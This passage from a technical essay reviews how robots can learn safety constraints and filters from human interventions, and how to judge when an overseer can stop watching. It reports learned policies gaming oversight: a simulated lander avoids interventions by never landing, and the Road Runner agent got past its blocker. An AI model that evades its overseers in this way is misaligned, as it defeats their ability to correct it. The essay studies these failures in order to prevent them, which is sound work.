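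Which of these happens depends on how readily the overseer intervenes. If she intervenes whenever the robot departs from the ideal action, the robot can avoid interventions only by behaving ideally. If she intervenes only when boiling water is about to touch someone, she will not intervene whether the robot carries the pan to the sink, carries it in circles or leaves it on the stove. An overseer who saves her interventions for serious danger therefore tells the robot very little about its task.

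The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. Their overseer, a simple program, stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, which met its training objective but meant that it never landed.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts from an earlier policy π₀ that knows something about the task, for example from copying demonstrations. Training then looks for a policy π that maximises the expected value of

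Σ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

The first term penalises interventions. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant ω sets how closely the new policy must resemble the old one. Training doesn't require knowing φ, because the program can record −1 for each intervention and 0 for every other step.

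A single decision in the kitchen shows the effect. For one decision, the best probability for each action is proportional to π₀ × e^(−φ/ω). With ω at 0.05, the robot's choices would be:

| Action | Earlier policy | Chance of an intervention | Avoiding interventions only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the pan close behind the cook | 90% | 50% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Carry it around her | 9.9% | 0% | 50% | 99% |
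| Stand still | 0.1% | 0% | 50% | 1% |

The fourth column assumes, as in RLIF, that the learning program favours variety among equally good actions. Under that assumption, the robot doesn't learn to prefer carrying the pan to standing still. With RIFT it does, because the earlier policy hardly ever stood still. But RIFT also leaves the dangerous action about 20 times as likely as in the fourth column, because the earlier policy chose it often. A smaller ω would make the dangerous action less likely, though in practice a very small value may require much more data.

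In the lunar lander tests, RIFT learned to land. When the researchers made the overseer object even to an expert program's landing speeds, RIFT came down more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. However, the earlier policy has to contain real information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained on interventions alone, which landed about half the time, RIFT barely improved it.

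They also tested overseers who reacted late, missed things or raised false alarms. The success rates of the finished policies were:

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for an intervention | 20% | 95% |
| Gives a false alarm in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Gives a false alarm in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

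RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so small differences in its column mean little. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed interventions did. Each false alarm ends the episode, so the robot gets no practice at what comes later, while a missed intervention only weakens the penalty. But these figures measure the policy after training, and a real robot could hurt people during training if its overseer missed that many interventions.

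Every intervention in these experiments was simulated. In most of them, the overseer was a program that knew the best policy and intervened when the robot's action was worse than that policy's by more than a set amount. The people in *Q-OIL* instead intervened when progress stalled, and the ranking of learning methods in that study changed with the model of the overseer. RIFT's lead over RLIF may therefore be smaller or larger with people. Training also took 2.5 million steps, so at five steps a second, someone would have to watch a real robot for 139 hours.

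The experiments also showed that a robot can easily learn to avoid interventions at the expense of its task. In one version, the learning program treated each stop as the end of the task, so the robot lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The policy learned to avoid interventions even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore counts the reward the robot could still have earned if the run had continued.

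### Avoiding interventions and knowing what is dangerous

RIFT produces a better policy, but not a safety constraint, which would forbid certain actions whatever the task. If a policy never selects an action, it is unclear from the policy alone whether the action is dangerous, useless for the task, or simply one the robot never tried.

In the lander task, for example, the simulated overseer intervened only in response to horizontal errors. RIFT's policies usually landed, but some crashed into the ground because they had learned to avoid interventions, and a hard landing had never triggered one.

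A change of task can expose the same gap in the kitchen. Suppose a robot has practised only carrying pans from the stove to the sink. The cook usually works at the right-hand counter, and the overseer intervenes whenever boiling water comes near her. The robot can avoid every intervention by keeping left, so it may never learn that the danger involves water or people. If its developer then has it carry pans to the dining table while the cook is laying out plates on the left, the robot will keep left and carry boiling water close to her.

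The robot might instead have learned to stay away from people whatever it is carrying. It would then pass the cook safely but be unable to hand her a spoon. With a constraint against carrying boiling water within half a metre of a person, the robot would do all three jobs correctly, provided it could recognise boiling water.

A penalty also differs from a prohibition because other rewards can outweigh it. In GAINS's real-world tests, an intervention subtracted 1 point from the robot's reward and each ordinary step subtracted 0.05. Ignoring the discount, a detour of more than 20 steps would reduce the total reward more than an intervention would. That trade-off may be reasonable when the risk is a badly inserted USB plug, but saving time never justifies a burn. If the developer later raises the reward for speed, the same penalty will protect the cook even less.

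The predictor in LaND is closer to a constraint than a trained policy is, because it estimates the risk of a disengagement for any steering sequence. A developer can therefore change the robot's destination without retraining the predictor. But it predicts when a person would have intervened during the original task, and the behavior they stopped was not always dangerous. Kahn and colleagues' robot learned to avoid driveways because its job was to stay on the sidewalk. If it had to deliver a parcel to someone's front door, the driveway might be the only way there.

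## Fitting an explicit safety constraint

A safety filter can check a robot's every proposed action against an explicit safety constraint, and the constraint still applies when the developer gives the robot a new job or policy. The Atari blocker of 2017 also worked this way, but its threshold had no guarantee about how many dangerous actions it would miss.

Newer methods fit constraints to several kinds of data, including when an overseer stopped the robot and which way they pushed it. Others use recordings of failures to infer which earlier states made failure unavoidable.

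### A region around flagged moments

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot's runs and stops each one as soon as it becomes unsafe. The state at that moment is flagged. A program uses the flagged states to mark out a region of suspect states, then raises an alarm whenever the robot enters it.

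The region has to be large enough to catch most future dangers. Feldman and colleagues set its size with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past examples to limit the chance of missing the next one. In its usual form, the method needs a program that gives low scores to states that look dangerous. An engineer takes 19 flagged states that were not used to build the program and sorts their scores from smallest to largest. If the next dangerous state comes from the same source as those 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest score is therefore 18 in 20. An alarm that sounds for every score up to that value will catch 90% of future dangers on average.

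With N flags and an acceptable miss rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Because k cannot be larger than N, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 flags. With 19 flags it can guarantee at most 95%, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 flags. The kitchen robot's overseer blocks one action every 8 hours, so collecting 999 blocks would take nearly 8,000 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. A simulator could supply dangerous cases faster. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* combines the same statistical method with a simulator and needs as few as 1/ε data points.

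The guarantee holds on average over the sets of flags the engineer might have collected, and a particular set can do worse. With 19 flags and a 90% target, about one set in twelve gives a threshold that catches less than 80% of future dangers.

Feldman and colleagues' own version does not need a separate scoring program or any flags set aside. The score of a new state is its distance to the nearest flag. To set the threshold, the program measures the distance from each flag to the nearest other flag and takes the k-th smallest of these distances. If that distance is 6 centimetres, the suspect region is everything within 6 centimetres of a flag. (In practice, the distance usually also covers speed and other measurements.)

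The guarantee holds even though the program uses each flag twice. Strictly, the new state should also count as a possible neighbour when the program measures the distances between flags, but an extra neighbour can only shorten those distances. Leaving it out therefore makes the threshold the same or larger, so the region contains at least the guaranteed share.

The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor measure causes many false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also using safe runs. They subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest flag, so a state close to both is less suspect.

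### When future dangers differ from past ones

The ranking argument works only if future dangers resemble the flagged ones. Feldman and colleagues tested this by simulating a drone that could start in either half of a room with obstacles in both, with the miss rate set to 5%. When a quarter of the flights that produced the flags had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the drone later started there. When none of those flights had started there, the miss rate rose sharply as upper-half starts became more common. If the kitchen robot's flags all come from the stove and the sink, the guarantee may not hold at the dining table.

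The constraint itself can also change which dangers the robot meets. In another simulation, the original drone collided with obstacles in 52% of its flights. Feldman and colleagues fitted a region to 25 collisions and tried several ways of using it, with 50 flights for each:

| Use of the 25 collisions | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Forbid the region at all times | 32% |
| Penalise entering the region | 30% |
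| Switch to a backup mode when the planned path enters the region | 14% |

Drones that always avoided the region took new routes and hit the corners of obstacles, where there were no flags. In the backup mode, the drone flew as before until an alarm, then steered towards a recorded flight that had been safe. This mode did better because flying as before meant that the dangers the drone met still resembled the flagged ones. A developer who adds a constraint to a robot should expect new kinds of mistake near the edge of the forbidden region and collect new flags there.

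The researchers also tested the method on a real drone. One of them watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, for example because the drone flew too low over a table or through a ladder. To let at most 5% of flights become unsafe without an alarm, they set the miss rate at 9.6%, since 9.6% of 52% is 5%. In 30 real flights, the modified drone passed higher above the table and went around the ladder.

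Two overseers may disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate region to each person's flags and checking how well each region covers the other person's flags. If the regions differ a lot, the filter can forbid both regions.

### Learning from the direction of a push

A flag shows that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done instead. A push also gives a direction for the correction. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses pushes to fit a constraint while the robot works. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot replans after every action, as Kahn and colleagues' sidewalk robot did.

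The constraint is a weighted sum of features of the plan, such as speed or position:

g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ≤ 0

An engineer chooses the features φ, and the robot has to learn the weights θ. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest value of

J − γ ln(−g)

where J is low when the task goes well. The second term grows without limit as g approaches zero, which keeps the plan on the safe side of the constraint. A larger γ keeps it further away.

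The program ignores how hard the person pushes, because people often push too far. It assumes that her push lowers this total when it is calculated with the right weights, and that she pushes before the robot breaks the constraint she has in mind. Each push therefore rules out weights under which it would have made the plan worse and weights under which the robot had already broken the constraint.

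Suppose the kitchen robot's constraint is θ₁v + θ₂c ≤ 1, where v is the pan's speed in metres per second and c is its closeness to a person, which rises from 0 at one metre to 1 at contact. Each weight lies between 0 and 4, and larger weights make the constraint stricter. The robot starts with both weights at the midpoint, 2. It benefits from moving faster, so let J = −v, and let γ be 0.1. As the pan passes 80 centimetres from the cook (c = 0.2), the planner picks a speed of 0.2 metres per second. The overseer pushes against the motion to slow it down.

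Slowing down lowers the total only if 0.3θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ ≥ 1. The robot was still within the constraint only if 0.2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ < 1. In the drawing, `#` marks the weights that satisfy both conditions, `.` marks those that are too lenient, and `x` marks those that are too strict:

```
 θ₂ (closeness)
  4 | . . . # # x x x x x x x x x x x
    | . . . . . # # x x x x x x x x x
    | . . . . . . # # # x x x x x x x
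    | . . . . . . . # # # # x x x x x
    | . . . . . . . . . # # # # x x x
    | . . . . . . . . . . # # # # # x
    | . . . . . . . . . . . # # # # #
  0 | . . . . . . . . . . . . . # # #
    +--------------------------------
      0                             4
                θ₁ (speed)
```

One push has ruled out 78% of the square. The program now moves to the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining strip and waits for the next push. Because the cut always passes through the current weights, starting from the centre guarantees that each push removes at least 1/r of what is left, where r is the number of weights. Constraints with more features therefore take more pushes to learn.

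In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a competing method that also used the strength of each correction needed about 240. The first method needed 25 to 30 corrections for a simulated arm with five weights. These corrections came from a program that knew the right constraint.

Xie and colleagues also recruited 15 people to play two simulation games, in which they used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a gate and a robot arm reaching through a narrow slot. Neither robot was given the opening's location. The researchers then applied the method to a real arm that poured water while moving. They report that robots can learn a constraint from a few tens of corrections. In the arm game, the constraint covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could pass through the bars without penalty, but a robot working beside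 a person also needs a constraint for its elbow.

The method can learn only what its features describe, and neither feature in the kitchen example describes the pan's contents. The program can sometimes detect that the right weights lie outside the range it is searching, because its estimate moves to the edge of that range.

Mistaken pushes are a more serious problem, because the program never restores weights it has ruled out. If an overseer pushes the pan forward just to speed it up, that push could permanently rule out the correct constraint. The reasons behind corrections therefore matter even more here than for methods that average over many examples.

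### Why the flagged moment is too late

Suppose a constraint forbids carrying a pan of boiling water within 10 centimetres of a person. In the earlier distance example, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travelled 13 centimetres before stopping. If the filter waits until the pan is 10 centimetres from the cook, the pan will hit her. The filter has to act at 23 centimetres, and sooner if she is stepping back towards the pan.

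An overseer who flags early builds some of this distance into her flags. *Reachability analysis* calculates it instead, by finding every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the forbidden region. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is negative inside the region. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that the robot's possible actions lead to. V is the smallest margin that the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot will enter the forbidden region whatever it does.

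For the pan, let ℓ be the gap to the cook minus 10 centimetres. If she stands still and braking is the robot's best option, the values are:

| Gap now | Speed | ℓ | Smallest gap after braking | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.5 m/s | +20 cm | 17 cm | +7 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.5 m/s | +10 cm | 7 cm | −3 cm |
| 20 cm | 0 | +10 cm | 20 cm | +10 cm |

In the second row, the pan is still outside the forbidden region, but it is too late to keep it out. In the third row, the pan is equally far from the region but safe, so no threshold on distance alone could separate the two rows.

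Engineers can calculate V exactly when they have equations for how everything moves, but they have none for a soft bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore calculated V inside a world model. A classifier learned ℓ from labelled images, and a reinforcement learning program learned V and a safety policy from imagined futures, so training caused no further spills on the real robot. *AnySafe* later built on this approach.

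In one simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, a red block fell 20% of the time with the filter and 36% without it, while successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

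The researchers also taught a real robot arm not to spill an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The filter stopped a person operating the arm by remote control from yanking the bag up by its closed end but let her lift it by its open end. Adding the filter to a policy that had learned bad habits reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 64%, though the robot still spilled in about a quarter of its attempts.

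A kitchen robot's developer could label precursor events as failures, such as every pass within 10 centimetres of a person while carrying something hot. Reachability analysis would then identify the earlier states from which the robot can no longer avoid those events. But if the overseer has already flagged early to allow for stopping, the calculation will add a second allowance and make the robot needlessly cautious. Labellers should therefore mark the event itself for this method, but the last moment at which the robot can still respond for Feldman and colleagues' method.

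The results also depend on what the world model has learned. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter classified every state that needed a right turn as unrecoverable. The opposite error, relying on a wrong prediction, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns of this error in unfamiliar situations. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) address such errors by combining learned reachability with conformal prediction that adapts as the robot runs. Adaptive methods like this limit the long-run average of errors, so several errors could still occur close together.

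### Safety critics

A *safety critic* estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation later. It resembles the Q function of Q-learning, with danger in place of reward:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the robot breaks the constraint at this step and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and a violation is certain to happen in two steps, the current score is 0.81. An action with an 81% chance of causing an immediate violation, and no later risk, gets the same score. This makes it hard to choose a threshold.

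In Nakamura and colleagues' block test, the choice of threshold greatly affected the results. With a threshold of 0.1, a filter based on a safety critic let a red block fall in 28% of attempts and left 4% unfinished. With a threshold of 0.05, it let a block fall in 22% and left 70% unfinished. The reachability filter let a block fall slightly less often and left no attempts unfinished.

Critics also tend to need many examples of failure. Feldman and colleagues trained a critic on the same 25 collisions they used for their own method. The drone still crashed in 50% of its flights, compared with 52% without protection. They point out that the critic's original developers used several hundred failures and then kept training it through practice.

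Recordings of failures can make a robot worse if training also teaches it to copy them. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses collisions only to train the estimate of how good each action is, while the policy copies only successful runs. This reduced collisions without lowering the success rate. In simulation, a robot trained on a mix of both kinds of recording collided in 14.8% of runs, compared with 12.3% for one trained on successes alone, although this difference is small relative to the variation between training runs.

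### How a filter changes an action

The simplest filter switches between two policies. Before each action, Nakamura and colleagues' program predicts the next state and calculates V. If V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays.

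A filter can also make the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. If the policy proposes moving the pan at 0.5 metres per second and the constraint allows 0.3, the filter sends 0.3. The robot keeps working instead of jerking to a halt beside a person.

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis, combines the two. Its safety critic lets low-risk actions through. For moderate risk, the program searches for a similar action with a lower risk, and for high risk it hands control to a recovery policy. In 100 trials with a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, the collision rate fell from 70% to zero, and the arm still reached its target every time. In a large simulated maze that a ball had to navigate, the share of runs with collisions fell only from 65% to 41%.

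When a filter refuses an action, the robot's safety depends on the action the filter substitutes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that refusing an action keeps the robot safe if the backup policy can always bring the robot to a safe state and keep it there. Braking meets that condition for a ball in a maze, but not always for an arm carrying a full cup.

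### What over-caution costs

A filter that refuses everything never misses a danger, so a low miss rate means little unless the filter also lets the robot work. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three filters for a ball in a maze with a movable block, all calibrated to miss about 2% of dangerous actions. They differ in how they compress the camera images:

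| Source of the compressed code | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Misses among dangers caused by the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 39% | 15% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 3% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but nearly half of all runs ended in a collision. The third filter prevented most of those collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. In the goal test, this filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, so a developer may do better to train a separate network for the filter.

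The last column shows that a filter can meet an overall guarantee and still miss a particular kind of danger. The first filter could not detect the block, but most dangerous actions involved the walls, so it still met the 2% target. A kitchen filter could likewise catch 98% of all dangers while missing nearly every lamp cord. Developers should check the miss rate for each kind of danger.

The filters refuse more safe actions when the permitted miss rate is lower. When the researchers lowered it from 2% to 0.2%, the third filter refused 28% of safe actions and the first refused 67%.

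Blocking even 16% of safe motions is a lot when dangerous ones are rare. If 25 of the kitchen robot's 12,000 motions are dangerous, a filter like the third would block 24 or 25 of them, but it would also block about 1,900 safe ones, nearly ten an hour.

### Constraints from spoken feedback

People in a kitchen are more likely to say what is wrong than to press a key. Xie and colleagues' method can use simple spoken commands because it needs only a direction. If the robot recognises "slower" or "left", it can treat the word like a key press or a push and rule out part of the space of possible constraints.

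A full sentence such as "Don't carry hot pans behind me" specifies both the load and the forbidden place, which might take dozens of pushes to convey. Xie and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used language corrections mainly to adjust a robot's reward. Setting a constraint with language needs more care, because the filter has to recognise a hot pan and the space behind a person every time they matter.

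Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, connect such words to camera images. An expert writes a rule, for example that a fragile cup near the edge of a table is unsafe. The program learns to recognise "fragile" and "near the edge" from images that may be labelled only by whether the scene breaks the rule. If it scores "fragile" at 0.9 and "near the edge" at 0.8, the combined score is 0.72. When the program reports a violation, a person can see which condition triggered it. Ye and colleagues note that vision-language models can also interpret spoken or written safety instructions, but their predictions are hard to verify.

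A new constraint should take effect without days of retraining. *AnySafe* makes this possible by training a single filter that takes the constraint as an input, so users can set a new one by showing the filter a picture. During training, it treats images from its own recordings as possible constraints. Users could also state a constraint aloud if another program found a matching recorded image to give the filter, and they could look at the image to check that it showed what they meant.

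Requests to relax a constraint need more checking than requests to tighten one. If the robot wrongly hears "keep away from the stove", it may do less work than it should, but if it wrongly hears "you can come closer", it could burn someone. Ye and colleagues have experts write all the rules because they think the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe. A household robot could apply a stricter rule immediately, and a looser one only after the robot's developer has tested it.

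## Deciding when the overseer can stop watching

A safety filter saves labour only if the overseer can eventually stop watching. Saunders and colleagues let the overseer stop as soon as the filter did well on held-out examples, which is reasonable for an Atari game. For a kitchen robot, the developer needs to know how many dangerous actions the filter would let through unsupervised, and 200 hours without letting one through is weak evidence about that.

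### Accuracy and misses

The kitchen robot made 12,000 motions in its 200 hours, and its overseer intervened in 65 of them, counting both blocks and takeovers. Suppose for now that every intervention prevented something dangerous. A filter that never refused anything would classify the other 11,935 motions correctly, so it would be 99.5% accurate while missing every danger. A filter that caught all 65 but also refused 16% of the safe motions would be far safer, though only 84% accurate.

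When dangers are this rare, accuracy mostly measures how a filter treats safe motions, so the decision to stop watching should depend on the miss rate instead.

### What 65 catches prove

Suppose the developer tests the filter on all 65 cases, none of which it saw in training, and it catches every one. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent dangers in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this formula for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

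m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 65 cases this is 4.5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, replaces the formula with 3/n and gives 4.6%.

| Dangers caught, with no misses | Miss rate could still be | Hours of watching at the kitchen's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 60 |
| 65 | 4.5% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 920 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,200 |

The last row represents about four and a half years of full-time work. Fifty robots running the same policy could finish in 184 hours each, but each would need its own overseer, so the total labour would be the same. A single miss would raise the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700. Accepting less certainty reduces the requirement slightly. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, needs about 45 failure-free runs to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, compared with 59 for 95% confidence.

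At a miss rate of 4.5%, a dangerous action would get past the filter about once every 68 hours. At 0.1%, one would get past about every 3,100 hours, although not every such action would injure someone. Showing that dangerous actions get through less than once in T hours takes about 3T hours of watching without a miss, even if the robot attempts them less often. If it attempted them a tenth as often, a miss rate of 1% would be as safe as 0.1% is at the current rate of attempts, but the 300 cases needed to show it would still take 9,200 hours to arrive.

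The same arithmetic applies to software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would take about three billion clean runs to certify a failure rate below one in a billion. It proposes proving mathematically that most cases are safe and testing only the rest. An engineer might similarly prove that a speed limit rules out some of a robot's possible collisions. Software testers can run the remaining cases at will, but testing a robot in a kitchen means staging the dangers or waiting for them to occur.

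The paper also uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them, though they need somewhat more data. The ordinary formula is unreliable for a developer who checks the tally every week and plans to end oversight as soon as the figure looks good enough, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak.

### When the cases are weaker than they look

The 4.5% figure assumes that the 65 cases are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If the overseer stopped the same pan beside the same sink six times in one evening, those stops should count as closer to one case than six. If the 65 interventions came from only 11 distinct situations, the miss rate could be as high as 24%.

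The figure also holds only if every intervention marked a real danger. Only 8 of the 40 takeovers broken down earlier prevented a burn or a collision. Adding the 25 blocks gives 33 dangers and an upper bound of 8.7%.

Finally, the policy has to stay the same. A robot that keeps learning will try new things, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a way past its blocker. Held-out examples could not have revealed this weakness in the blocker because they came from the same early period as the training examples. Conformal guarantees have the same limitation.

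A small share of unfamiliar dangers can account for most of a filter's misses. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of familiar dangers and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of dangers are unfamiliar, the overall miss rate is 1.1%, eleven times the rate measured on familiar dangers. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back for several periods to label new data as the robot's behaviour shifts. A more cautious developer would freeze the policy at the handover and treat each update as a new robot, since tests on old recordings can show whether the filter still catches old dangers but can't reveal which new ones the updated policy will create.

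### Outcomes that nobody sees

When an overseer or a filter stops an action, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies it in lending, where lenders see repayments only from the applicants they accept.

In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number. Raising it makes the model more confident in a group with one tenth of the applicants and less confident in the group with the rest. With complete records, the best setting is zero. Any higher setting makes the lender refuse the larger group, and retraining on only the accepted applicants then pushes the number to its maximum. A filter that refuses every reach past the cook's left shoulder could likewise grow stricter with each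 retraining, because it never collects evidence that some of those reaches would have been harmless.

Valdrighi and colleagues address this by keeping the refused cases in the training data, assuming a range of possible outcomes for each, and training against the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can stray, but it does not reveal what would have happened in those cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that we can assess neither the person's accuracy nor the machine's where outcomes are missing.

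Simulation can help estimate what would have happened if a human had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo replays the moments when a human operator switched off the automation. The simulator starts from the car's recorded position and speed and runs the software version that was driving at the time. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded path, the simulator replaces that recording with a model of human reactions, since a driver behind might well have braked. It then checks again for contact.

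In 6.1 million miles driven with operators in 2019, over 99.9% of these disengagements would have led to no contact. Operators had switched off the automation for many reasons, few of them related to safety. Still, in simulation, there were 29 contacts that the operators had probably prevented. This is more than the 18 that actually happened, counting both these miles and another 65,000 driven without an operator. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". A simulation of kitchen work would have to predict whether the cook would have paused to wipe her hands, which is harder than predicting that a driver will brake.

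The dangers the overseer overlooked are a bigger worry, because the log records them as allowed. A filter trained on that log learns to treat them as safe, and a test on the same log counts those mistakes as correct. If the overseer missed one danger in ten, the filter could catch everything she stopped and still miss 10% of the dangers.

A second person can expose some of these cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that another person might have labelled a case that the first left unlabelled. Suppose a reviewer watches recordings of the kitchen robot's motions, cut off before any intervention, and marks 60 as dangerous, including 52 of the 65 that the overseer stopped. The reviewer found 52/65, or 80%, of the dangers the overseer stopped. If the reviewer found the same share of all dangers, there were 60/0.8 = 75 in total. Together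 the two people caught 73, so about 2 escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because both people can easily overlook the same cord.

### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Developers may be tempted to hand over when interventions become rare. Suppose the kitchen robot's overseer intervenes 65 times in the first 200 hours and 26 times in the next 200. At least three explanations fit:

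| Explanation | Dangerous attempts | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has improved | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| The overseer now notices only 40% of dangers | 65 | 26 | 39 |
| People are in the kitchen only 40% as often | 26 | 26 | 0, until they return |

The number of interventions is the same in every row, so the developer needs other measurements. Hours of shared work would show whether the kitchen was quieter. Close passes help separate the other two explanations, because a sensor counts them whether or not the overseer is paying attention. If interventions per shared hour have fallen by 60% while close passes have stayed level, the overseer has probably become less attentive or more trusting.

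The overseer's trust affects the filter as well as the statistics. Zhu and colleagues explain that when interventions come late, a method that treats behaviour the overseer doesn't interrupt as good learns an overly optimistic cost function. An inattentive overseer can therefore make the robot look ready for the handover and teach its filter to be more permissive.

### How long people stay vigilant

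Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when they tested radar operators. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that performance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events to watch for are rare, as they are for a person watching a mostly reliable robot.

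Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and found the watching stressful. Electronics360 reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% in a similar test with 60 drivers. However, *Mind the road* found no overall change in reaction times during a drive, only a slight slowing when the car was automated.

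Long waits between events also slow people's responses. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each of its significant changes. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. The kitchen overseer waits about three hours between interventions.

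The closest parallel to a handover is an experiment by Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Twenty-two people supervised a simulated car on five 25-minute drives over about two weeks. The car drove flawlessly until the end of the last drive, when it ignored a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier without warning. Nineteen people intervened only after passing the sign or not at all. Of these, six came within 1.5 seconds of a collision and two hit the barrier. A monitor had tracked the participants' gaze throughout and warned them whenever they looked away for too long.

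Another 23 people drove the same route in a car that regularly warned them it could not handle the situation and asked them to take over. They reacted faster to the silent failure. Four had a close call, including one collision. The two groups took part months apart, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that regular practice at taking over keeps people more ready to intervene than flawless automation does. It also suggests that an overseer becomes less useful as the robot improves, so keeping one is not necessarily the safe choice.

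### Handing over in stages

A developer can begin by running the filter silently. It records what it would have refused, while the overseer stays in charge and does not see its verdicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on human oversight of AI-written software, recommends having people judge before they see the machine's answer, because otherwise they tend to adopt it. With the filter from the accuracy example, 200 silent hours would produce these results:

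| Filter | Overseer | Motions | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Stops | 65 | A danger that both caught |
| Allows | Stops | 0 | A miss, or an intervention for another reason |
| Refuses | Allows | 1,910 | A false alarm, or a danger that she overlooked |
| Allows | Allows | 10,025 | A safe motion, or a danger that both overlooked |

Reviewing all 1,910 refusals that the overseer disagreed with would take one person under 11 hours at 20 seconds a clip. The bottom row is harder to check. If a reviewer watched 300 of those motions at random and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of them could still be dangerous by the rule of three, or about 100 in all. Starting with the close passes is more efficient, because any danger is more likely to be there.

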